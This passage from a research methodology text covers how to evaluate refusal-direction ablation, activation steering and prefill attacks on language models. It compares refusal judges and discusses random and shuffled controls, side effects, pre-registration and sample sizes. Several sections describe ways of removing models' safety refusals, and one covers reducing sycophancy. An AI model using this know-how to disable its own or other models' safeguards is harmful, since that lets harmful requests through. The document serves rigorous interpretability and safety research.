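### What did the model write instead of a refusal?

Take a hypothetical ablation that reduces refusals on 100 harmful requests from 95 to 5. The 95 outputs that aren't refusals consist of 35 harmful answers, 20 evasions and 40 incoherent texts. Even judges that work exactly as designed would report this differently:

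| Judge | Report on the 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 5 refusals, 95 non-refusals |
| Safety classifier | 35 unsafe, 65 safe |
| Language model asked only whether the output is a refusal | Between 5 and 25 refusals, depending on how it treats evasions |
| Language model or person scoring harm and coherence separately | 35 harmful, 25 coherent and harmless, 40 incoherent |

The ablation nearly always works according to the phrase list, but only 35 outputs did what the model had previously refused to do. We can't tell from the 40 incoherent texts whether the model would have refused if it could still write sentences, so an ablation that did no damage might have produced anywhere from 35 to 75 harmful answers.

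Arditi and colleagues scored answers with both a list of refusal phrases and a safety classifier because they knew that each would miss some cases. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained any of the list's 12 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". The classifier was Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. An ablated Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal and then gave a harmful outline, so the answer counted as a refusal even though the classifier labelled it unsafe. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that it is round, in an answer that contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful.

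In Llama-3 8B, the ablation reduced the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that the classifier labeled safe from 97 to 15 percent. At least 14 of the 100 answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. The ablation had a very large effect, but 85 percent is a better estimate of that effect than 99 percent.

A phrase list misleads more for some models and interventions than for others. Kwon found that 94 percent of the non-refusals produced by a prefill attack were coherent harmful text. By contrast, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that many lost refusals in Gemma-2-9B-IT became deflections, which change the subject without openly refusing. It used a model judge to separate these from formal refusals. One ablation reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 75 percent, but 15 of those 25 percentage points became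 deflections. On another group of prompts, refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent while deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent.

Phrase lists do worse on reasoning models, which express refusals in more varied ways. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses by hand and compared two automatic judges with the labels. The phrase list never labelled an answer as a refusal, but it identified only 36 percent of the refusals (9 of 25, judging by the overall accuracies). If this model refused every request, the phrase list would give a refusal rate of 36 percent. A Llama Guard classifier identified 84 percent of the refusals and 88 percent of the answers.

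A researcher can correct for errors like these if the error rates are known. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the judge recognises and $c$ the share of other outputs that it classifies correctly. The refusal rate that the judge reports is then

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}.$$

Given the classifier's error rates, a reported refusal rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true rate of $(0.20 - 0.12)/0.72$, or about 11 percent. This figure is rough, because 25 examples of each type leave the error rates uncertain by 6 or 7 points. An ablation may also change the error rates. A classifier that has only seen fluent text may treat gibberish as safe, and an experimenter who takes "safe" to mean "refused" would then count a broken model as cautious. The hand-labelled sample therefore has to include ablated outputs.

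A language model can act as a more flexible judge, but its verdict depends on what it is asked. Marshall and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B whether each response was a refusal, which doesn't show whether the other responses made sense. The StrongREJECT benchmark, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to fix this. Its judge gave refusals a zero and scored other answers on how specific and convincing they were, so a vague or useless answer got a low score. In more recent work, such as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the judge scores harm and coherence on separate scales from 0 to 5. Separate scores are more informative because a single low score could mean either a careful refusal or nonsense.

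Model judges' verdicts also differ from people's and from each other, as Frank's comparison of evasion rates showed. Having people read the outputs is the best check available, although it is slow and readers can disagree about evasions too. It works best on a random sample of outputs from both the ablated and the unmodified model, with the source hidden, because readers who know an output came from the ablated model may be quicker to judge a vague answer harmful.

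### Did the ablation damage anything else?

Two interventions can have the same effect on refusal and very different side effects. In Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the refusal direction with subtracting the full difference in means. Both reduced refusal phrases to 1 percent, and the classifier labeled 15 and 16 percent of answers safe. They also measured how well each modified model predicted the original model's answers to harmless instructions. The original model assigned the tokens in its own answers a geometric mean probability of about 82 percent. This fell to 81 percent with ablation and 64 percent with subtraction. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, including those of harmless requests that had little of the refusal direction to remove.

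Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. In the five models in their main results, the largest from each family, ablation raised some scores and lowered others, by at most 1.4 points on MMLU (general knowledge), 0.7 on ARC (school science) and 1.5 on GSM8K (school mathematics). Among all 13 models, Qwen 7B did worst, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard in presenting these benchmark questions without the chat format, so the scores may not reflect damage that appears only in conversation. The comparison on harmless instructions covers some of that damage. The largest loss there was in Yi 34B, where the average probability fell from 83 to 77 percent.

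TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five main models, and by up to 5.9 points across all 13. A fall in every model is unlikely to be noise, but it is unclear what it means. Many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often rejects the premise, which is close to refusing. For example, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The ablated model answered that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

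The fall could be part of the intended effect, if the direction controls a general tendency to push back against requests. The ablation could also have made the model less accurate as a side effect. Scoring the questions about sensitive topics separately from the rest would help distinguish the two, because a loss on plain factual questions would be hard to explain as less refusal.

### Showing that an ability is preserved

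Arditi and colleagues report that the ablated models' scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA lie within the 99 percent confidence intervals of the original scores, except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. The benchmarks therefore detected no loss in the other models, but a small loss could have gone undetected. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 questions, so the 99 percent interval around Llama-3 8B's original score extends about 3 points on either side, and a real loss of 2 points would usually fall inside it.

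With fewer questions, even serious damage can go undetected. Suppose a model's score falls from 75 to 67 on a test of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, so the fall isn't statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 5. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a researcher could pass more easily by using a smaller test.

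An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an ability was preserved. The researcher first states a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The ability counts as preserved only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. A 90 percent interval is standard because it amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one against a loss larger than the margin and one against a gain larger than it. Using fewer test items makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

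Applying a margin of 2 points to three of Arditi and colleagues' results gives three different outcomes. The intervals below treat the two scores as independent samples, with 14,042 questions for MMLU:

| Result | Change | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, MMLU | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.1 | Preserved |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | −1.6 | −4.4 to +1.2 | Undecided |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −9.5 to −3.1 | Damaged |

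Neither of Llama-3 8B's changes is significant, but only the MMLU result is precise enough to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

Comparing the two models question by question gives a narrower interval. If the score is about 75 percent and the ablation has no effect, a comparison of independent samples needs about 8,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 2-point margin. If both models answer the same questions and only 5 percent of the answers switch between right and wrong, about 1,100 questions are enough. GSM8K would then be large enough for an undamaged model to pass. Llama-3 8B's result would still be undecided, because the interval around its change of −1.6 points would run from about −2.6 to −0.6.

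The margin has to depend on what the claim will be used for. A loss of 2 points might be harmless in a study of how refusal works but matter a great deal to someone who plans to deploy the model. Similarly, when an ablation seems to leave refusal unchanged, a researcher can claim that the direction has no effect only if the interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter for that purpose.

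### A joint criterion

Each measure so far can give a good result for a bad reason, so a successful ablation has to pass several at once. For refusal, the criterion could look like this:

1. On held-out harmful requests, the share that the model answers coherently and in substance rises by at least 70 percentage points.
2. At least 95 percent of outputs are coherent, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
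3. On each benchmark of an unrelated ability, the 90 percent interval for the change lies within 2 points of zero.
4. Adding the direction at a stated strength makes the model coherently refuse at least 80 percent of harmless requests.

The numbers are only examples, but a researcher should set them before seeing the results. The effects should also be clearly larger than those of ablating random directions. All four conditions apply to a stated setting, which includes the system prompt and whether a reasoning model writes new reasoning.

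The hypothetical ablation with 40 incoherent texts would fail the first two conditions even though refusals fell by 90 points. The result for Llama-3 8B is much better. The share of answers that the safety classifier judged harmful rose from 3 to 85 percent, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. But nobody scored the coherence of each output, and the GSM8K result is inconclusive. So the evidence that the direction controls refusal in this model is stronger than the evidence that it controls nothing else.

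An ablation that meets only some of the conditions can still support a narrower claim. If adding the direction causes refusals but removing it doesn't stop them, the direction can produce refusal, but the model can also refuse without it. If removing the direction stops refusals but adding it doesn't cause them, refusal may need the direction together with something else, or the added dose may be too small. If the outputs become incoherent, the researcher can try a smaller dose or the affine correction and test again on new prompts.

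Adding the direction is a useful test because damage alone is unlikely to explain the result. A broken model may stop refusing, but it probably won't start writing fluent refusals to questions about yoga. The test doesn't establish what the direction represents, though, since adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also made Llama 3 refuse.

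## Which controls show that the effect belongs to the direction?

Comparing a model with and without an intervention shows that the intervention did something, but not that the choice of direction mattered. To find that out, a researcher repeats the experiment with something else in the direction's place. Each of these controls tests a different rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation | What has to stay the same |
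|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance of this size would do | Size of the change, layers and token positions |
| Directions from shuffled labels | The procedure gets an effective direction out of any two groups of prompts | Prompts, estimation method and search |
| Average activations from harmless prompts | Any replacement would do, because the effect comes from erasing what was there | Layer and position of the replacement |
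| Unrelated features | Any direction that the model uses would do | Size of the change and source of the features |
| Networks with random weights | The method finds structure in any network | Architecture, data and analysis |

### Matching the size of the disturbance

For activation addition, the control is a random vector scaled to the length of the vector under test. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector rarely has a large component along the direction under test.

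Ablation is harder to match, because the size of the change depends on the size of the activation's component along the direction. Ablating $k$ random directions removes on average $k/d$ of the squared length of a $d$-dimensional activation. With one direction and 4,096 dimensions, the part removed is typically 1/64 as long as the activation. If the refusal component were a fifth as long as the activation, ablating it would cause a change about 13 times as large. A random ablation may therefore have no effect only because it changes the activation too little. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the component that the real ablation removes.

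In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) ablated random directions in the Qwen 3 family of reasoning models. In the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, ablating up to five random directions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 22 to 45 percent. Ablating a single difference-in-means direction raised it to 80 percent. The chosen direction clearly had a larger effect, but someone who compared it only with the unmodified model would have attributed to it some of the effect of disturbing the model in general.

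In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged. This is weak evidence that the effect belongs to the difference-in-means direction, because ablating that direction raised compliance only to 7 and 6 percent in these models. The smallest model was more sensitive to random ablation than the 8B model, even though the share removed was the same (five directions out of 2,048 and ten out of 4,096). The smallest model's refusals may have been easier to disrupt because it already answered about a fifth of the harmful requests before any ablation.

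### Restoring refusal under a prefill attack

Kwon's study of prefill attacks, which supply the first words of the model's answer, used several controls, one of which overturned its most striking result. The study is a single-author preprint, mostly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Under the attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused at most 7 percent of harmful requests. Kwon tested whether refusal would return if the harm signal were put back at the start of the answer, where the attack acts. To do this, Kwon used activation patching, which means recording activations in one run of a model and inserting them into another.

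In the first test, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from the end of plain harmful prompts. Refusal rose to 100 percent at three of the four layers tested and to 97 percent at the other. Inserting the average activation from harmless prompts gave exactly the same rates, so the rise is not strong evidence that the harm signal drives refusal. In Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, both replacements restored refusal to 100 percent at all four layers.

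The harmless average also produces this result, so the harm signal can't explain it. Kwon concludes that either replacement disrupts the continuation the attack had set up. The model can still read the harmful request, so it goes back to refusing.

In the second test, Kwon left the original activations in place and added only a harm direction, taken from a probe, at the positions of the answer. After a search over four layers and three strengths, Kwon fixed two settings and ran each on 100 harmful requests. The controls were 24 random directions, scaled to the same length and set at right angles to the harm direction. The brackets after the harm direction's rates and the differences give 95 percent confidence intervals:

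| Setting | Refusals restored, harm direction | Refusals restored, mean of 24 random directions | Range of the random directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, strength 1 | 48% (38 to 58) | 14% | 0 to 60% | 34 (22 to 46) |
| Layer 8, strength 1.5 | 33% (24 to 42) | 16% | 0 to 60% | 17 (6 to 28) |

On average, a random direction therefore has 29 percent of the harm direction's effect at layer 12 and nearly half at layer 8. The rerun on separate prompts, described earlier, gave a similar difference at layer 12 (42 against 13 percent).

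Harmless requests under the same attack are a further check, because a vector that made the model refuse everything would also restore refusal of harmful requests. At layer 12, the harm direction led the model to refuse 12 percent of harmless requests, and the random directions led it to refuse 3 percent. At layer 8, the figures were 0 and 4 percent.

The position where the vector is added needs a control too. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of the answer, counting the words supplied by the attack as part of it. Adding it to the first half restored 42 percent of refusals, about as much as adding it to the whole answer (41 percent). Adding it to the second half restored only 6 percent, even at double strength, so the effect depends on where in the answer the direction is added. In a later check, Kwon left out the supplied words and added the direction only to tokens that the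 model had generated itself, and refusal rose to 3 percent at most.

A third intervention outperformed its random control by a much wider margin. Kwon averaged the activations early in the answer, both with and without the attack, subtracted the attacked average from the unattacked one, and added the difference to attacked runs on new requests. This restored 74 percent of refusals, while a random vector of the same length restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the two figures were 69 and 2 percent.

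The vector is a difference between two averages, so it is a single direction, although Kwon describes using it as restoring the model's full refusal state rather than a single direction. Without the attack, the model is already writing a refusal at those positions, so the vector may represent the wording of a refusal in progress instead of the decision to refuse. Comparing it with random vectors can't settle which, because random vectors represent neither.

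### Better than average, or better than nearly all?

If the direction under test had no special status, its rank among random directions would be a matter of luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a test based on this idea for comparing a trained network with randomised ones, and it works equally well for directions. If $b$ of $B$ controls do at least as well as the real direction, then

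$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

A direction with no special status, ranked alongside 24 random directions, has a 1 in 25 chance of coming first and a 2 in 25 chance of coming first or second.

At layer 12, the harm direction restored 48 percent of refusals and the best random direction restored 60 percent. At least one random direction did better, so $p$ is at least $2/25 = 0.08$. At layer 8, the harm direction restored 33 percent and four random directions restored more (35, 37, 53 and 60 percent), so $p = 5/25 = 0.20$. The rerun on separate prompts used only six random directions, so its $p$ could not have been lower than $1/7 \approx 0.14$.

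The harm direction fails the rank test at both settings by the usual 5 percent standard, but the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. Both results can hold because the intervals compare the harm direction with the average of the random directions, while the rank test measures how often a random direction does at least as well.

Suppose 10 percent of random directions restored 60 percent of refusals and the other 90 percent restored 9 percent. The average across all random directions would be about 14 percent. With 1,000 random directions, the standard error would be only half a percentage point, and a direction that restored 48 percent would be far above the average. But about one random direction in ten would still do better, so $p$ would stay near 0.10 no matter how many more the researcher tried.

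The interval is enough to support the claim that the harm direction does more than a typical disturbance of the same size. It doesn't establish that refusal returns because of what the direction represents, since some random directions did more. Kwon set the random directions at right angles to the harm direction but not to any refusal direction, so the successful ones may overlap with a refusal direction by chance. Or they may disrupt the attack's continuation, as the harmless average did. Measuring how each successful direction affects harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

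A $p$ of 0.08 isn't good evidence against the harm direction either. With 24 controls, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.04, and a single control that does as well as the real direction raises it to 0.08. To reach 0.05, a researcher needs at least 19 controls if none does as well as the real direction, and at least 39 if one does. Random directions are easy to produce, so most of the added work is generating and judging the extra answers.

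### Shuffled labels

Random directions don't test the procedure that produced the real direction. Subtracting one group's mean activation from another's always yields some vector, which tends to lie in the dimensions along which activations vary most. A random direction is spread evenly over all the dimensions, including many that the model may hardly use. So the difference in means between any two groups of prompts might affect behaviour more than a random direction would.

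To check whether the effect belongs to the direction, the researcher shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels and computes a new direction from the same prompts. If the original direction was the best of 130 candidates, the researcher should choose the new one by the same search. The researcher then scales the new direction to the length of the original.

A plain shuffle can leave some of the real difference in the new vector. With 128 prompts of each kind, one shuffled group will typically contain 68 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, and the other group the reverse. The new vector then keeps about 6 percent of the true difference, and scaling the vector up enlarges that part. In the earlier example where 100 dimensions carried all the scatter, the true gap was $10s$ and the noise was $1.25s$ long. The shuffled vector would contain about $0.6s$ of the true difference, so its cosine with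 the true direction would be roughly 0.45 or −0.45. Putting exactly 64 prompts of each kind in each group prevents this.

### Dose and sign

Random and shuffled directions can both change behaviour if the dose is large enough. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how small models sometimes decline factual questions they can't answer and sometimes invent an answer. Declining these questions is different from refusing harmful requests, but the tests are the same.

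Kazei took 30 questions to which Qwen3-1.7B normally invents an answer and added a refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt. When the added vector was 0.9 times as long as the activation, the share of answers that began like a refusal rose from 10 to 97 percent. Three random directions and one computed from shuffled labels had no comparable effect when the added vector was shorter than the activation. With a vector longer than the activation, one of the random directions made the model stop declining some questions that it normally declines.

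The dose mattered even more for Gemma 2 2B. In the first experiment, the refusal direction turned 87 percent of invented answers into refusals, but the doses in that experiment were 6 to 25 times the typical length of the activations. Kazei then repeated it with smaller doses and two random directions:

| Dose, as a multiple of the activation's length | Refusal direction | Two random directions |
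|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 30% | 3 to 7% |
| 0.92 | 40% | up to 20% |

The effect remains, but at less than half its original size. In relative terms, the refusal direction also differs more clearly from its controls at the smaller dose, so a researcher who reports only the dose with the largest effect may be choosing the one where it is hardest to judge whether the effect is specific to that direction. With two random directions, the rank test can't give a $p$ below $1/3$, so these results are better treated as a check on the dose than as a precise test.

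Reversing the sign of the vector is another control that takes little compute. A push that only damages the model should have similar effects in both directions, while a push along a meaningful direction should have opposite effects. The refusal direction passed this test in Qwen. Subtracting it at 1.2 times the activation's length turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers and left 93 percent of originally correct answers correct. Kazei also tested a direction that was supposed to track whether an answer would be correct. Adding and subtracting it had similar effects, which suggests that they came from the size of the push rather than its direction.

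A direction can pass all these controls and still have less effect than its name suggests. At the 0.9 dose, 97 percent of Qwen's answers began like refusals, but only 30 percent went on to refuse. The rest went on to answer. When Kazei left the activations unchanged and made the model begin with the same opening words, about a third of the answers again ended as refusals. The direction seems to have selected the first word, and the model then continued as it would have after that word anyway. However, the comparison used only 30 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference between the two methods.

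### Unrelated features

Directions that the model already uses are a more demanding control than random ones. Researchers can get such directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can compare the feature of interest with others picked at random from the same autoencoder.

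Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, used this control with a feature linked to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers while adding the feature's direction to the activations. If the added vector supplies the sycophancy during training, training should change the weights less to produce it, and the model should be less sycophantic once the vector is removed. In the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the rate of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

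Three random features had little effect in the smallest model, but at strong doses in the largest model they could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, or more. So a fall in sycophancy was not enough to show that the chosen feature was responsible. Strong doses could also degrade the answers, and a model that writes repetitive or unclear text will flatter less.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the vector's sign mattered. Subtracting the sycophancy direction during training should leave the model more sycophantic than adding it, so they measured this gap at three small doses. The average gap was larger for the sycophancy feature than for any of the three random features, in all three models. If the sycophancy feature were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 4 chance of showing the largest gap in each model, and a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in all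 three if the models are independent. This is fairly good evidence that the effect is specific to the sycophancy direction at small doses, but it would be weaker if they adopted the measure only after seeing the random features catch up at large doses.

The controls gave little reason, however, to credit the sycophancy feature with improving safety. Wang and colleagues had hoped that a less sycophantic model would refuse more harmful requests. At the dose that cut sycophancy by 53.5 points, direct refusal in the largest model rose by only 1.7 points, and random features could match or exceed such gains.

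### Networks without the mechanism

All the controls so far change the intervention. Another approach applies the same analysis to a system that can't contain the mechanism. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using standard analysis methods of the time, they found voxels whose activity seemed to respond to the photographs.

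The cause was running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. In an image with 50,000 voxels, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 will flag about 50 voxels by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these false positives.

A language model with random weights is the equivalent of the dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which several popular methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. For example, sparse autoencoders found features that looked interpretable in untrained models.

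The paper's experiments show that a correction for multiple comparisons doesn't always help, because the effect in a random network can be real. The first experiment tested whether probes could use the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in a set of 1,000 sentences. The researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

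This happens because a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a sentence preserves a good deal of information about which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that some words are common in bad reviews. The probe's accuracy then reflects information in the input as well as anything the network computes, and comparing that accuracy with guessing can't separate the two.

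Two other tasks gave more favourable results for the trained models:

| Task | Model | Null model | Layers that beat the null models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | All weights random | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia 160M | Later layers random, trained word embeddings kept | Final layers |

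In the third task, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Those embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with guessing, they would have credited its layers with geographical information that was already in the embeddings.

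The choice of null model depends on the question. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings. A partly trained copy of the model can show when in training the structure appeared.

The number of null models limits what a search over layers can show. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. A simple correction for testing 12 layers multiplies this by 12, so no layer could reach the 5 percent standard. A more efficient test compares the best layer of the trained model with the best layer of each random network, so that both benefit equally from the search.

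A model with random weights is a suitable control for testing what a probe can read, but not for testing what causes refusal, because it produces gibberish with or without an intervention. A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training, is a better control for refusal. Kwon used one to interpret another result on prefill attacks.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the words the attack supplied, and refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, and only 1 percent of answers were refusals. Matching the amount mattered because the supplied words received only about 8 percent of the attention, while a few tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, received far more.

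The base model showed the same dependence on the supplied words, which weakens the evidence that the safety-trained model regained a safety mechanism those words had suppressed once it stopped attending to them. Cutting attention to the words reduced the share of the base model's answers with harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while the matched control left it at 64 percent. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 68 to 30 percent, compared with 66 percent for the control. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly because language models continue text in the way it began, whether or not they have had safety training.

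## How should success criteria be stated before the experiment?

Each of these tests requires a researcher to choose prompts, a judge, a dose, controls and a threshold for success. Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, measures and decision rules before the results exist, so that the results can't influence these choices.

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and psychologists took up the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should also register behavioural experiments on AI agents, which put language models through economic games, moral dilemmas and other tasks designed for people.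 Running one more version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can vary the prompt, the model, the settings and the rules for discarding answers.

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. A simulation covered 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying choices such as the model family, system prompt, questions and treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

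Interpretability researchers have the same freedom, and they also choose layers, token positions and doses. Some evidence suggests that registration helps. Vaccaro cites findings that registered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Less selective reporting would explain this, but researchers who register may also differ from those who don't.

### What to fix, and why

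| Item | What to write down | Risk if the researcher decides later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, such as necessity or sufficiency, with the model version, settings and kinds of prompt | A failed test of a strong claim becomes a success for a weak one |
| Main outcome | The one measure that decides the result | With five independent measures, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% |
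| Judge | Its version, instructions and cut-offs, and a way to settle disagreements | The researcher can pick the judge that reports the larger effect |
| Layer and position | Where the direction comes from and where the intervention applies | The best-scoring layer looks better than it is |
| Dose | The size of the change, and the layers and tokens it covers | A large enough dose will change almost any behaviour |
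| Test prompts | The full list, or the source and the rule for drawing from it | Awkward prompts disappear from the set |
| Exclusions | Rules that don't depend on the effect of the intervention | The researcher looks for faults only in unfavourable cases |
| Controls | Their type and number, and how they match the real intervention | A control that does too well looks like a mistake and drops out |
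| Sample size | The number of prompts and the rule for stopping | The experiment ends at a favourable moment |
| Threshold | The smallest effect that would support the claim | Whatever effect appears counts as large enough |
| Result against the claim | The results that would refute it | Every disappointing result becomes "inconclusive" |

Researchers using Vaccaro's template are also asked to provide the complete wording of every prompt and the history of pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is acceptable, but readers need to know about the other fourteen.

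*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) sets a criterion for a whole class of claims. Removing the proposed mechanism must weaken the behaviour, transferring its activations must transfer the behaviour, and both effects must persist when the surface form changes but the meaning doesn't. To apply such a rule, a researcher still has to decide how much weaker the behaviour must become and how many changes of form the effects must persist across.

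Some thresholds need an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a calculation that splits what a model writes along the refusal direction into contributions from each part of the model. The contributions should add up to the total, but the check only required them to reach at least 90 percent of it. The first calculation left out a rescaling step that this model applies to each part's output, and it passed with a sum of 305 percent. Reblitz-Richardson changed the accepted range to between 90 and 110 percent, and the corrected calculation came to 99.99 percent.

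### How many prompts does a test need?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If each condition has its own prompts, and the true refusal rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, the number of prompts needed per condition is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

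To tell 30 percent from 10 percent, this gives $(1.96\sqrt{0.32} + 0.84\sqrt{0.30})^2/0.04$, or about 62.

As with the benchmark comparisons, running the same prompts in both conditions usually takes fewer. Some requests provoke refusals much more readily than others, and comparing each request with itself removes this source of variation. Only the requests whose outcome switches then matter. If a share $d$ of them switch in either direction and the net change is $\delta$, the number of prompts is

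$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\Big)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The saving is greatest when the ablation removes some refusals and creates none:

| True refusal rates | Separate prompts, number per condition | Same prompts in both conditions, no new refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 62 | 37 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 77 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 155 |

Suppose instead that an ablation lowers the refusal rate from 20 to 10 percent by stopping refusals on 13 percent of requests and causing new ones on 3 percent. The researcher then needs about 124 prompts. If a request's outcome in one condition were unrelated to its outcome in the other, the researcher would need about 202, as many as each condition would need with separate prompts.

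All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. If 100 prompts come from ten templates and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the prompts provide only about as much information as $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.2)$, or 36, independent prompts.

If an ablation leaves no refusals on 100 prompts, the upper limit on the true refusal rate is 3 percent, the same as the limit on the miss rate of a monitor that missed none of 100 attacks. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no refusals is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is 2.95 percent. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of prompts.

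Reblitz-Richardson used the rule of three to question a result from GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers. Inserting an argument for refusing into the model's reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests, while inserting an argument for answering reversed none of its seven refusals of harmful ones. The score for this asymmetry was 1.0, the maximum, with a zero-width confidence interval. But under the rule of three, 0 reversals out of 7 is consistent with a true reversal rate of up to 43 percent (35 percent by exact calculation). In a later test, arguments of increasing strength reversed six out of ten refusals.

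The plan also needs a stopping rule. Someone who plans 100 prompts, tests for significance after every 20 and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually summarise interventions with a single estimate, even when they monitored the evaluation as it ran or steered it towards suspected failures. Asiaee proposes "anytime-valid" statistics, which remain correct whenever the researcher stops. A simpler solution is to fix the number of prompts and look at the results once.

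### A complete plan

Suppose a researcher has found a candidate refusal direction in Model M, a hypothetical chat model, using only estimation and selection prompts. Before running any test prompts, the researcher registers this plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the direction stops most of Model M's refusals of plain harmful requests in English, with no system prompt, and removing random directions does not |
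| Direction | Difference in means at layer 14 and the last token of the prompt, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The researcher deposits the vector with the plan |
| Intervention | Directional ablation at every layer and token position. The model always picks the most probable token and stops after 300 |
| Main outcome | The rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answers coherently and in substance |
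| Judge | A named version of a language model, with fixed instructions, scores harm and coherence from 0 to 5. An answer counts if both scores are at least 3. Two people label 100 outputs without knowing which condition they came from, and if their agreed labels match the judge's on fewer than 90, people label every output |
| Test prompts | 200 harmful requests from a source not used before, without near-duplicates, and 200 harmless ones. The researcher deposits both lists |
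| Exclusions | None. The researcher repeats any run that crashes |
| Controls | 39 random directions, matched in size to the real ablation |
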